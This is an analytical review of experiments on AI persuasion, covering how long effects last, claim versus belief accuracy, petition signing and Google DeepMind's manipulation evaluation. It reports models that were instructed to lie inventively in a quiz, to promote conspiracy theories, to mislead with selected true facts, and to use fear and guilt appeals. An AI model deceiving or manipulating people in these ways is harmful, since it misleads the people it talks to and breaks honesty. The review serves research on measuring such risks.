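Attitudes matter when people later vote, argue with a friend or answer a pollster, so the effect that counts is the one that remains by then. If ratings are a guide to votes, a referendum campaign that held the AI conversations from these studies ten months before the vote would need about seven times as many of them to get the same result as it would on the eve of the vote (12.9 ÷ 1.9). A change in stated voting intention also has to last until polling day to affect the result.

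The distinction doesn't quite match the one between attitudes and behaviour. A signature counts as soon as the campaign collects it, but a monthly donation is worth little if the donor cancels after the first payment, and a shopper can return a purchase. For those outcomes, researchers need to check later whether the person has reversed the decision. A high retention share is therefore essential evidence about some kinds of influence but nearly irrelevant to others, such as fraud, where the victim needs to stay persuaded only until the bank transfer goes through.

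Fading also matters less if the persuader can talk to the person again. These experiments all measured the lasting effects of a few short conversations, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. A second conversation might restore the lost points, build on what remained, or have little effect because the person has already heard the arguments. None of the follow-ups above tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future research.

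### Persistence and demand effects

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that lasting effects are evidence against both inattentive answering and politeness as explanations for the results. They are right about inattention, but a follow-up was hardly needed to rule it out. Random assignment spreads careless participants evenly across groups. If they click at random, they pull both groups' averages towards the same value, which shrinks a treatment effect and can't create one.

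The follow-up can't show how much of the initial 12.9-point effect was politeness, because nobody knows independently how fast real persuasion fades. If politeness had disappeared by the follow-up, the 1.9 points remaining were all real persuasion. If real persuasion doesn't fade, the other 11 points were politeness. If a fifth of it lasts, 9.5 of the initial points were real and 3.4 were politeness. If about 15% lasts, nearly all of the initial effect was real.

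Politeness could also have affected the follow-up answers. The same researchers asked the same three questions about the same issue, so a persuadee who recognised them could have guessed again which answer the researchers wanted, or tried to repeat an earlier answer. That seems unlikely after ten months but is more of a concern for the follow-ups at two weeks and one month.

The comparison with human persuaders is some evidence that lingering politeness doesn't fully explain the later ratings. Politeness should have raised ratings in both groups, yet they were still 1.5 points higher in the AI group. It could still explain this difference if the AI's more forceful case made the wanted answer easier to remember.

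Researchers could learn more by having a different organisation, with no visible link to the experiment, ask the same people about the policy among dozens of unrelated questions. People would then have little reason to be polite about the conversation, which the survey would never mention. If the survey took place the day after the conversation, any drop from the immediate effect would combine politeness with one day of fading, so the drop would give a rough upper limit on the demand effect.

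## Whether persuaded people end up with more accurate beliefs

To learn whether persuasion leaves people better informed, researchers have to compare what people believe with the truth, because an opinion can last for ten months and still be wrong.

Whether persuaded people end up with more accurate beliefs is a different question from whether the persuader's claims are accurate, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a persuader wants someone to believe that crime in their town has risen, when it has fallen by 10%. The persuader could describe three real burglaries from last month, and the listener would end up with a false belief even though every claim was true. A false claim can also produce a true belief, as when someone uses an invented statistic to convince a doubter that the Moon landings were real.

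The accuracy of an AI's claims is easier to measure than the accuracy of people's beliefs, because a fact-checker needs only the transcript. Measuring belief accuracy requires questions with known correct answers, and most policy questions don't have one. "The government should scrap inheritance tax" is a statement about what ought to happen, so a participant who moves from 40 to 60 on the agreement scale hasn't become more or less accurate. Researchers could test people's knowledge of relevant facts before and after a chat, such as how many estates pay the tax, but two people can agree on all of those facts and still disagree about the tax.

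### A quiz with an unreliable partner

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, also cited as Schoenegger et al.) avoided the problem by using a quiz. In the first of its two experiments, 888 people each answered ten questions with two possible answers. 180 of them worked alone, 354 discussed each question in a chat with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

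For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuadees knew that the persuader might be a person or an AI, and that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful". The researchers paid persuadees for correct answers and human persuaders when persuadees chose the assigned answer.

Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with a made-up one, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. A third kind asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. Claude's instructions presented the task as a game in which lying was allowed, and it lied inventively. To make one person doubt that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it claimed his ship was the Endeavour and that people mix the two up because Darwin wrote about beagles.

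Paying persuadees for correct answers makes demand effects less likely than with an attitude rating, because persuadees can expect to lose money if they choose an answer they think is wrong just to please the researchers.

### Compliance and accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of persuadees who choose the answer the persuader argued for. In this invented example, 100 people in each group answer a question that half of them would get right on their own.

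| Group | Choose the right answer | Choose the wrong answer | Compliance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 50 | 50 | – | 50% |
| Persuader argues for the right answer | 75 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| Persuader argues for the wrong answer | 25 | 75 | 75% | 25% |

Both persuaded groups have a compliance rate of 75%, but accuracy rose by 25 points in one and fell by 25 points in the other. If the researchers pooled the groups, they would find high compliance and no change in accuracy.

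In the real experiment, Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions. Its overall compliance rate was 67.5%, compared with 59.9% for humans.

| Outcome | Claude | Human persuaders | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Compliance, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Accuracy, persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
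| Accuracy, persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

When a question has two possible answers and the persuader argues for the correct one, the compliance rate should equal the accuracy rate. The two rates that Liu and colleagues report differ by several points, probably in part because some questions were forecasts whose answers nobody knew at the time. For those questions, they scored compliance by whether people's answers followed the recent trend.

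Measured by compliance alone, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it told the truth. But people working alone got 70% of the answers right, so when a persuader argued for the right answer, compliance included many choices that people would have made anyway. Compared with the group working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders likewise raised or lowered accuracy, by 7.8 points in each case.

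Deceptive arguments had more answers to change than truthful ones did, so those figures also don't show that lies persuade better than the truth. Without persuasion, about 70 answers in 100 would have been correct and only about 30 wrong. Claude's truthful arguments reduced errors by about 41% (12.2 ÷ 29.8), and its deceptive ones reduced correct answers by about 22% (15.1 ÷ 70.2). That difference may have little to do with truth, because people who would have been wrong were often guessing and had no firm belief to give up.

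The difficulty of the quiz affects whether truthful or deceptive persuasion looks more effective. When Liu and colleagues removed twelve questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, the gain from Claude's truthful arguments grew to 15.3 points and the loss from its deceptive ones shrank to 10.9. They suggest that future quizzes use questions that about half of people get right, so that accuracy would have equal room to rise or fall.

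### Money, confidence and trust

Participants earned money for correct answers, so changes in their accuracy also changed their earnings. If the bonus rose in proportion to the number of correct answers, ten truthful arguments from Claude would have increased it by about 17%, and ten deceptive ones would have reduced it by about 22%. With human persuaders, the increase and the decrease would each have been about 11%.

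Each person heard both truthful and deceptive arguments, and the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Averaging the accuracy figures for Claude's truthful and deceptive arguments gives about 69%, compared with 70% for people working alone. But talking to Claude made people more confident in their answers. They reported an average confidence of 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for those working alone. People who talked to human persuaders were also more confident, at 75.3%, with an average accuracy of 70%.

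People became more sceptical of Claude over the ten questions. Its compliance rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about 1 point with each question, while theirs held steady. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, and compliance with its truthful arguments did not clearly fall.

Some persuadees remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After this happened, overall compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Well-informed people are more likely to have this experience and are harder to persuade anyway, which might explain some of the drop. But the same would apply to people who caught a human persuader arguing for a wrong answer, and their compliance barely changed. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude, though by then they had accepted some of its false answers.

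Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3. They replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies, including real ones, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills. People working alone got 75.3% right. Truthful arguments from DeepSeek raised accuracy to 83.6%, and deceptive ones lowered it to 57.8%. On the question types used in both experiments, DeepSeek had a higher compliance rate than human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human results came from the first experiment, not from random assignment within the second.

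### True and false claims about policy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the persuaders' claims in their studies of political attitudes, because they had no correct answers to compare people's opinions with. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a language model with web search rated 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

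That average conceals a trade-off. Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

| Change to the persuader | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer release of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |

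The third change shows that the trade-off isn't universal, although the gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance. Instructions to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive strategy, but they made the strongest persuaders less accurate. With them, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

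In conversations with the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Those settings therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. A persuaded person could end up with more true beliefs and more false ones, and their rating of a policy wouldn't show how many of each they had gained.

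The trade-off might arise because false claims are especially persuasive, or because a model asked for more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts to include inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the standard instruction to use facts. However, the fabrication instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

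Hackenburg and colleagues' later comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers suggests that true and false claims persuade about equally well. Across 13 conditions, the link between claim density and persuasion weakened when the researchers counted only accurate claims, with R² falling from 0.89 to 0.75. A drop is expected if false claims persuade as well as true ones, because excluding them discards information that helps predict persuasion. With only 13 averages, the drop would be weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also report that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links to persuasion.

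Persuadees were poor at noticing inaccuracy. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in the ratings. Errors in the automated fact-checking would weaken the correlation somewhat, but probably not enough to hide a strong relationship. Persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

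If people can't check claims during a chat, they may rely on how sure the persuader sounds. In the quiz, Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than human persuaders, which statistically accounted for part of its lead. But in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, AI used such words less often than humans, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its advantage. A confident tone may matter more in a brief exchange about trivia, where there is little time to give reasons, than in a 14-minute argument about policy.

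### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Earlier experiments on conspiracy theories used AI only to talk people out of them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in both directions, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and was then randomly assigned to an AI that argued for or against it.

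An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so people who came to believe a theory more strongly nearly always ended up with less accurate beliefs.

| AI persuader | Change in belief, arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief, arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
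| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows come from separate experiments, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the two directions. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards had little effect, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

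These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, with no control group. The 25.7-point gap between the two directions in the first experiment is reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. But splitting it into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the AI raised it by 15.6 points and lowered it by only 10.1. Costello and colleagues defend this assumption by citing earlier studies, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their belief.

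Although the average shifts were equal, large shifts were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The AI arguing for a theory tended to make many people slightly more willing to believe it, while the AI arguing against one led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. This may favor accurate beliefs, since people who move that far are more likely to have changed their minds than to have become a little less sure.

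Still, people preferred the AI that was misleading them. On average, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it had given them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have enjoyed having their suspicions confirmed.

### Misleading people with the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, 5.9% of its claims were false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment, and its effect on belief fell by almost two-thirds. Its arguments against the theories were about as effective as before.

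Part of the reduction came from the 15% or so of those conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory. It often ended up arguing against it as it collected accurate facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. But even when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it was without the instruction, so requiring accuracy also weakened its case.

It didn't eliminate the effect, because a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention and leaving out the context. Psychologists call this paltering. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not far below the overall averages. Claim accuracy is therefore an unsafe substitute for belief accuracy, even when the fact-checking is perfect, because checking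 each sentence doesn't catch this kind of deception.

The fourth experiment compared newer models, which had explicit permission to invent evidence. About 41% of Claude's claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish that honesty helps, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuaders gain influence by lying more.

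By contrast, GPT-5.2 tried to promote a conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, and argued against the theory in 63%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

Immediately afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had a second AI conversation rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Some of that fall may be a demand effect, because people who have just learned that they were misled can easily tell which answer the researchers want. Because the correction came so soon, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Reductions in conspiracy belief have lasted for two months, but a person left with a new suspicion might look for more evidence of it or forget it within a week.

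### Ability and how a persuader uses it

The change in accuracy depends on how much influence a persuader has and on whether it argues for correct or incorrect answers. To estimate influence alone, researchers can test each persuader arguing for correct answers and for incorrect ones, then average the sizes of the two effects. In the quiz, this average is 13.7 points for Claude and 7.8 for the human persuaders.

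Claude appears to have had a similar advantage over humans when arguing for right answers and for wrong ones, so averaging the two probably hides little, even if telling the truth well and lying well are separate skills. Claude's lead in compliance was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, but this difference may reflect a ceiling rather than a special talent for deception. Humans already had 85% compliance when they argued for right answers, which left Claude little room to do better. Odds ratios are less affected by this ceiling. On the 42 questions of moderate difficulty, the odds of compliance were 1.54 times as high with Claude as with a human when both argued for the right answer, and 1.64 times as high when both argued for the wrong one.

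Someone deciding whether to trust an AI adviser needs to know how often it will argue for the right answer, as well as the average size of its influence. An adviser with Claude's two effects would make people more accurate on average if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, because 0.55 × 12.2 roughly equals 0.45 × 15.1. For human persuaders, whose effects were equal in both directions, the threshold is 50%. These thresholds depend on the difficulty of the quiz, and they hold only if an honest mistake is as persuasive as a deliberate lie.

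Test results also depend on a model's willingness to mislead. A safety test that measured only how far GPT-5.2 could raise belief in conspiracy theories would give it a very low score. That score would fairly describe how it behaved when asked to mislead but would understate how persuasive it is, since it lowered people's belief by 14 points. To estimate what the model could do if someone got around its refusals, researchers would also need to measure how much it sways people when it argues for true claims.

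## Experiments that score the same conversations on several outcomes

An experiment has to measure both attitudes and actions to show whether the AI that changes the most minds also gets the most people to act. Two studies from spring 2026 measured both after the same conversations. One, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, used real petitions in Britain. Google DeepMind ran the other in three countries, with choices about policies, investments and health supplements.

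### A signature on a real petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. Each experiment used eight petitions, and software randomly assigned one to each participant. For example, the Woodland Trust petitioned governments to protect trees, and the Electoral Reform Society petitioned for seats in parliament to match votes.

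The conversations averaged about seven minutes. Afterwards, people counted as having signed only if they completed the petition form with their name and email address, so the measure leaves out those who only said they would sign.

Filling in the form is free, but it takes a little effort, gives up some privacy and probably brings unwanted emails. A completed form is also what a petition's organisers want, so researchers don't have to guess how it relates to a more important outcome. But it doesn't distinguish enthusiastic signers from reluctant ones. The software sent people's details to the petition site without storing them for the researchers, which protected privacy but left no way to check later whether the names and addresses were genuine.

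Researchers outside AI also use petitions to measure political action. In *Mobilizing Europe’s citizens to take action on migration and climate change*, Giebler, Giesseke and colleagues (2025) compared political engagement across the 27 EU countries using people's willingness to support petitions.

### Signing rose more than support

In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also had three other ways to help the organisation:

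- They could donate any part of a bonus, which was worth £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 at random.
- They could click on the screen up to 100 times, raising 3p for the organisation with each click.
- They could leave the money they had raised with the organisation or switch it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

People who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 8p more on average, or an extra 4.9 percentage points of their bonus. They also made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation. This was the largest of the three effects, and leaving the money was the only one of the three choices that cost participants nothing.

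The models had instructions to get a signature, which probably explains why signing rose so much more than donations. In the Save the Children experiment, Claude argued for donating and raised donations by 21p out of a £1 bonus. A small effect on donations may therefore mean only that the AI was asking people to do something else.

In the second experiment, petition signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Participants also chose where to send 25p of charity money, and those in the persuaded group were 6.1 points more likely to choose the petition's organisation. Ratings of the petition rose by 0.15 standardised units and ratings of the organisation by 0.18.

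A 19.7-point rise in signing corresponds to at least 0.44 standardised units under the rough conversion from odds ratios, whatever share of the control group signed. The effect on signing was thus about three times the effect on support for the petition. Effects on what people do are usually smaller than effects on what they say, as in the experiments on intentions that Webb and Sheeran reviewed.

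The reversal may partly reflect that many people already supported the cause but hadn't been asked to sign. The control group had the same chance to sign, but after a chat about a topic such as recycling. The treatment effect therefore combines the effects of the AI's arguments, several minutes of attention to the cause, and a direct request. It could also include a demand effect, since signing is an easy way to please researchers whose chatbot has just asked for a signature. A useful extra control group would talk to a chatbot that described the petition and asked for a signature without arguing for it.

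Hackenburg and colleagues replaced most of the models and prompts and two of the petitions between the experiments, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show that newer models are better at getting signatures. The prompt that supplied facts about the issue was used in both experiments, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. So something other than the new prompts probably contributed, but the study can't show whether it was the models, the petitions or the participants.

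Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, including face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The effects in their own experiments were comparable to those in the other studies, and often larger. The comparison is limited, though, because the studies they reviewed varied widely and canvassers have to stop people who aren't being paid to listen.

### Better arguments, but no more signatures

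Hackenburg and colleagues compared the conditions to see whether those with larger effects on support for the petition also had larger effects on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the fifteen conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero, although correlations across so few conditions are imprecise.

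After each chat, people rated how much they had learned on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, conditions where people reported learning more also had larger effects on support (r = 0.87), but not on signing (r = −0.15). The correlations were almost the same in the second experiment (0.85 and −0.16).

Part of the link between learning and support could come from how participants answered. They rated both after the conversation, and someone who enjoyed the chat might give higher ratings on everything. This may not affect signatures in the same way, since they aren't ratings. The researchers also randomly assigned the instruction to provide facts, and that comparison doesn't rely on participants' reports of what they learned.

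| Instruction to the AI | Effect on petition support (standardised units) | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts about the issue, first experiment | 0.20 | 12 |
| Follow one of 200 randomly chosen prompts, first experiment | 0.07 | 13 |

Instructing the AI to give facts nearly tripled the effect on support but did not increase the number of signatures. The same kind of instruction was the most effective in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where the only outcome was a rating. A prompt chosen on the basis of that study would have changed opinions more without producing more signatures.

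### Eight strategies

The second experiment tested whether techniques aimed directly at action would work better. Every model had the same basic instruction to get a signature, plus one of eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the other seven as it saw fit | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
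| Commitment escalation | Win agreement in steps, from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
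| Information on the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The four strategies in the middle of the table averaged about 19 points, judging from the overall average of 19.7. All eight strategies worked, but facts about the issue ranked last for signatures, even though they were among the best ways to raise support.

With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two strategies has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points either way. The 7.5-point gap between the top and bottom strategies is too large to attribute to chance, but the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could be. A campaign would have good grounds to avoid relying on facts alone, but much weaker grounds for choosing among the top three.

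Participants rated how strongly they had experienced each technique. Each strategy generally scored highest on its own technique, and the combined strategy scored high on almost all of them. So the lack of difference between the strategies wasn't due to the models ignoring their instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy may matter considerably more for attitudes than for behaviour, because effects on support ran from 0.02 to 0.25 standardised units, more than a tenfold difference, while the best strategy for signing was only about one and a half times as effective as the worst. But the ratio for support is so large because its smallest effect is close to zero. The gap between best and worst was 0.23 units for support and 7.5 percentage points for signing, which is at least 0.17 units by the same rough conversion. The strategies may therefore have differed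 about as much in their effects on signing as in their effects on support. Signing differs from support in that even the worst strategy had a large effect.

That common effect might come from the several minutes on one cause and the request to sign that all the conversations shared. If so, getting people to start the conversation matters more than the choice of technique, as Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest.

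### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. A party that sends undecided voters leaflets explaining its tax policy is trying to persuade them. If it phones its own supporters on election day to ask when they plan to vote, it is mobilising them.

Attitude ratings and signature counts can rank two AIs in opposite orders. Suppose that 50 people rate a petition at 3 out of 7 and another 50 rate it at 6. One AI moves everyone in the first group from 3 to 4. This raises the average rating by half a point, but 4 is only the middle of the scale, and nobody in that group signs. Another AI changes nobody's rating but gets ten of the people at 6 to fill in a signature form that they would otherwise have closed.

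Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern. They counted people who began above 5 on the 7-point scale as supporters. The conversations raised ratings mainly among non-supporters and raised signing mainly among supporters. A further check indicated that a ceiling effect didn't explain this.

This split alone doesn't prove that the AI used two different abilities. People probably need to feel fairly strongly about a cause before they give a campaign group their email address. If an AI raised everyone's enthusiasm by the same amount, it could push some supporters past that point while leaving most non-supporters short of it. Comparing the instructions gives better evidence for separate mechanisms, because supplying facts increased the effect on support but left signatures unchanged.

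For the first experiment, the researchers preregistered (recorded in advance) only their analyses of the average effects on the six outcomes. Their analyses of the correlation across conditions, the role of information and the link with learning were exploratory. They preregistered all three for the second experiment and got similar results, which makes it much less likely that the first results were flukes produced by trying many analyses. The split between supporters and non-supporters remains exploratory.

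If the pattern holds up, tests that score only attitudes will miss people who agree with a cause but haven't acted on it. They may also lead campaigns, and anyone worried about campaigns, to focus on the wrong audience. However, the actions studied were easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to harder changes, such as getting vaccinated or changing diet.

### Google DeepMind's four outcomes

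In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. They ran nine experiments, with one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country.

About a third of the participants read slanted flip cards. The others had at least five exchanges with the AI, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or favour a risky fund. For half of these people, the AI was instructed to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. For the rest, it was given the goal but instructed not to deceive anyone.

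Everyone gave a 0–100 rating or allocation before and after, and then faced two requests. The researchers turned the answers into four yes-or-no outcomes.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip | Crosses from support to opposition, or the reverse, as the persuader wanted | Moves the larger share of an imaginary £1,000 to the promoted fund | Switches preference to the promoted supplement |
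| Belief strengthening | Already on the persuader's side, and moves at least halfway to the end of the scale | Already favours the promoted fund, and moves at least half of the remaining money into it | Already prefers the promoted supplement, and moves at least halfway to the end of the scale |
| In-principle commitment | Agrees to sign a petition anonymously | Asks to talk to a financial adviser | Asks to talk to a health adviser |
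| Monetary commitment | Gives up some of a bonus as a donation | Invests some of an extra bonus | Gives up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

Each person could count towards only one of the two belief outcomes, depending on their starting belief. Someone who started at 40 and talked to an AI arguing for a policy could count only towards flipping. People who started at exactly 50 were in the strengthening group, whichever side the persuader took.

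The halfway rule requires a larger change from people who start lower on the scale. A person at 50 has to reach 75 to count as strengthened, but a person at 90 needs to reach only 95. This partly corrects for the ceiling, but it also means that a small slip of the slider can count as a stronger belief.

Signing the petition in this study required much less than signing the one in the British study. Participants said whether they wanted to sign anonymously, and those who agreed could add a short statement of support, but nobody had to give a name or an email address. Both studies report effects on "petition signing", but only the British study counts signatures on a campaign's own website.

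### Which outcomes moved

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios comparing the AI with the flip cards. A value of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome and instructions to the AI | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, told to manipulate | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
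| Flip, given only the goal | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Strengthening, told to manipulate | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Strengthening, given only the goal | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| In-principle, told to manipulate | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
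| In-principle, given only the goal | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Monetary, told to manipulate | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |
| Monetary, given only the goal | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

On public policy, the AI beat the cards on both belief outcomes and on petitions, but not clearly on donations. In finance, it beat them on both belief outcomes and on investing the bonus, but not clearly on requests for an adviser. On health, its only clear success was flipping beliefs, and only when it had instructions to manipulate. When it had the goal but no such instructions, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

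In the policy results, the odds ratio was 1.34 for petitions and 1.25 for donations. These are too similar to show that AI can get people to sign a petition but not to donate. Donations were rarer, at 12% of the card group compared with 34% for petitions, so the same number of participants gives a less certain estimate for donations.

The gap between beliefs and commitments is wider, especially in finance, where the odds ratios were above 3 for beliefs and at most 1.52 for commitments. But the two kinds of outcome aren't closely matched, because the AI wasn't arguing that people should ask for an adviser.

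### Cards that persuade

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, stresses that the AI was least effective on health and that success in one field didn't predict success in another. The health result looks rather different in the numbers behind the odds ratios. Here are the shares of people who counted as a success in the card group and in the group whose AI was told to manipulate, calculated from the study's published counts.

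| Outcome | Public policy: cards, AI | Finance: cards, AI | Health: cards, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip | 31%, 49% | 35%, 65% | 46%, 55% |
| Belief strengthening | 47%, 56% | 17%, 49% | 58%, 59% |
| In-principle commitment | 34%, 40% | 17%, 20% | 20%, 21% |
| Monetary commitment | 12%, 15% | 52%, 62% | 10%, 11% |

On health, the AI strengthened the beliefs of 59% of the people whose beliefs it could have strengthened, a higher share than in finance or policy. Its effect on health looks weak because the share for the cards was almost as high. In finance, the AI's share was lower, at 49%, but the cards' share was only 17%. The very high odds ratio in finance, 4.76, is therefore due in good part to ineffective cards.

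Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually persuasive, and suggest this was because they had presented the cards as reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The reviews included lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes or waking with a clear head. The finance cards contained analysts' arguments, which people may trust less than a fellow customer's review, and the policy cards claimed to summarise search results.

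The AI may also have been weaker in the health conversations, where participants rated it as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than in the other two fields. The researchers think its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Both explanations could be right, but comparing the AI with the cards can't show whether the AI was weak or the cards were strong.

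The raw shares of people who changed their answers don't settle the question either, because some would have changed them without any persuasion. To measure how much the cards and the AI each changed people's answers, Akbulut and colleagues would need a group that saw neither. Comparing the AI with cards may suit a regulator worried about chatbots replacing leaflets, but it can't show on which topics AI can influence people most.

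### Whose petition?

After the conversation, the software showed each participant a policy petition that matched their own final opinion, although Akbulut and colleagues define the outcome as the odds of signing a petition that matches the AI's goal. For example, if the AI argued for facial recognition by the police and a participant was still against it at the end, that participant saw a petition against it.

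These descriptions can fit together in two ways, and the published counts, which include every policy participant, are compatible with either.

Perhaps any signature counted. If so, a participant who found the AI's arguments irritating and signed the opposing petition would count as a success for the AI. The outcome would measure how willing people were to act on their opinion after a discussion, and a stimulating chat could raise it without persuading anyone.

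A signature may instead have counted only if the petition matched the AI's goal. In that case, people who ended up on the other side could not have counted, because they never saw that petition. The outcome would then partly repeat the belief measures, since each person who switched to the AI's side would become able to sign a petition that counted.

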